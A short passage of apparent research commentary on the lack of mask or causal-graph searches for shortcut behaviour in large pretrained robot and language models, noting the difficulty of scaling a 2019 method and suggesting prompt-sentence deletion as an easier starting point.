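Nobody appears to have run a search over masks or causal graphs on a large pretrained robot or language model. Gerigk and colleagues changed cues they had planted, and Guo and colleagues withheld a known input from a small module attached to π0.5. The search over 153,600 features used a policy trained for a single task. Xing and colleagues showed that policies trained on OXE take shortcuts but didn't identify which ones. They suggest causal analysis or counterfactual tests as future work.

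Scaling up the 2019 method would be difficult. Hiding the whole camera image would also hide the objects the robot has to handle, so the search would need finer visual features. Those were already hard to separate in Atari games. Language models may be an easier place to start, because deleting one sentence from a prompt is a precise intervention that requires only computation.
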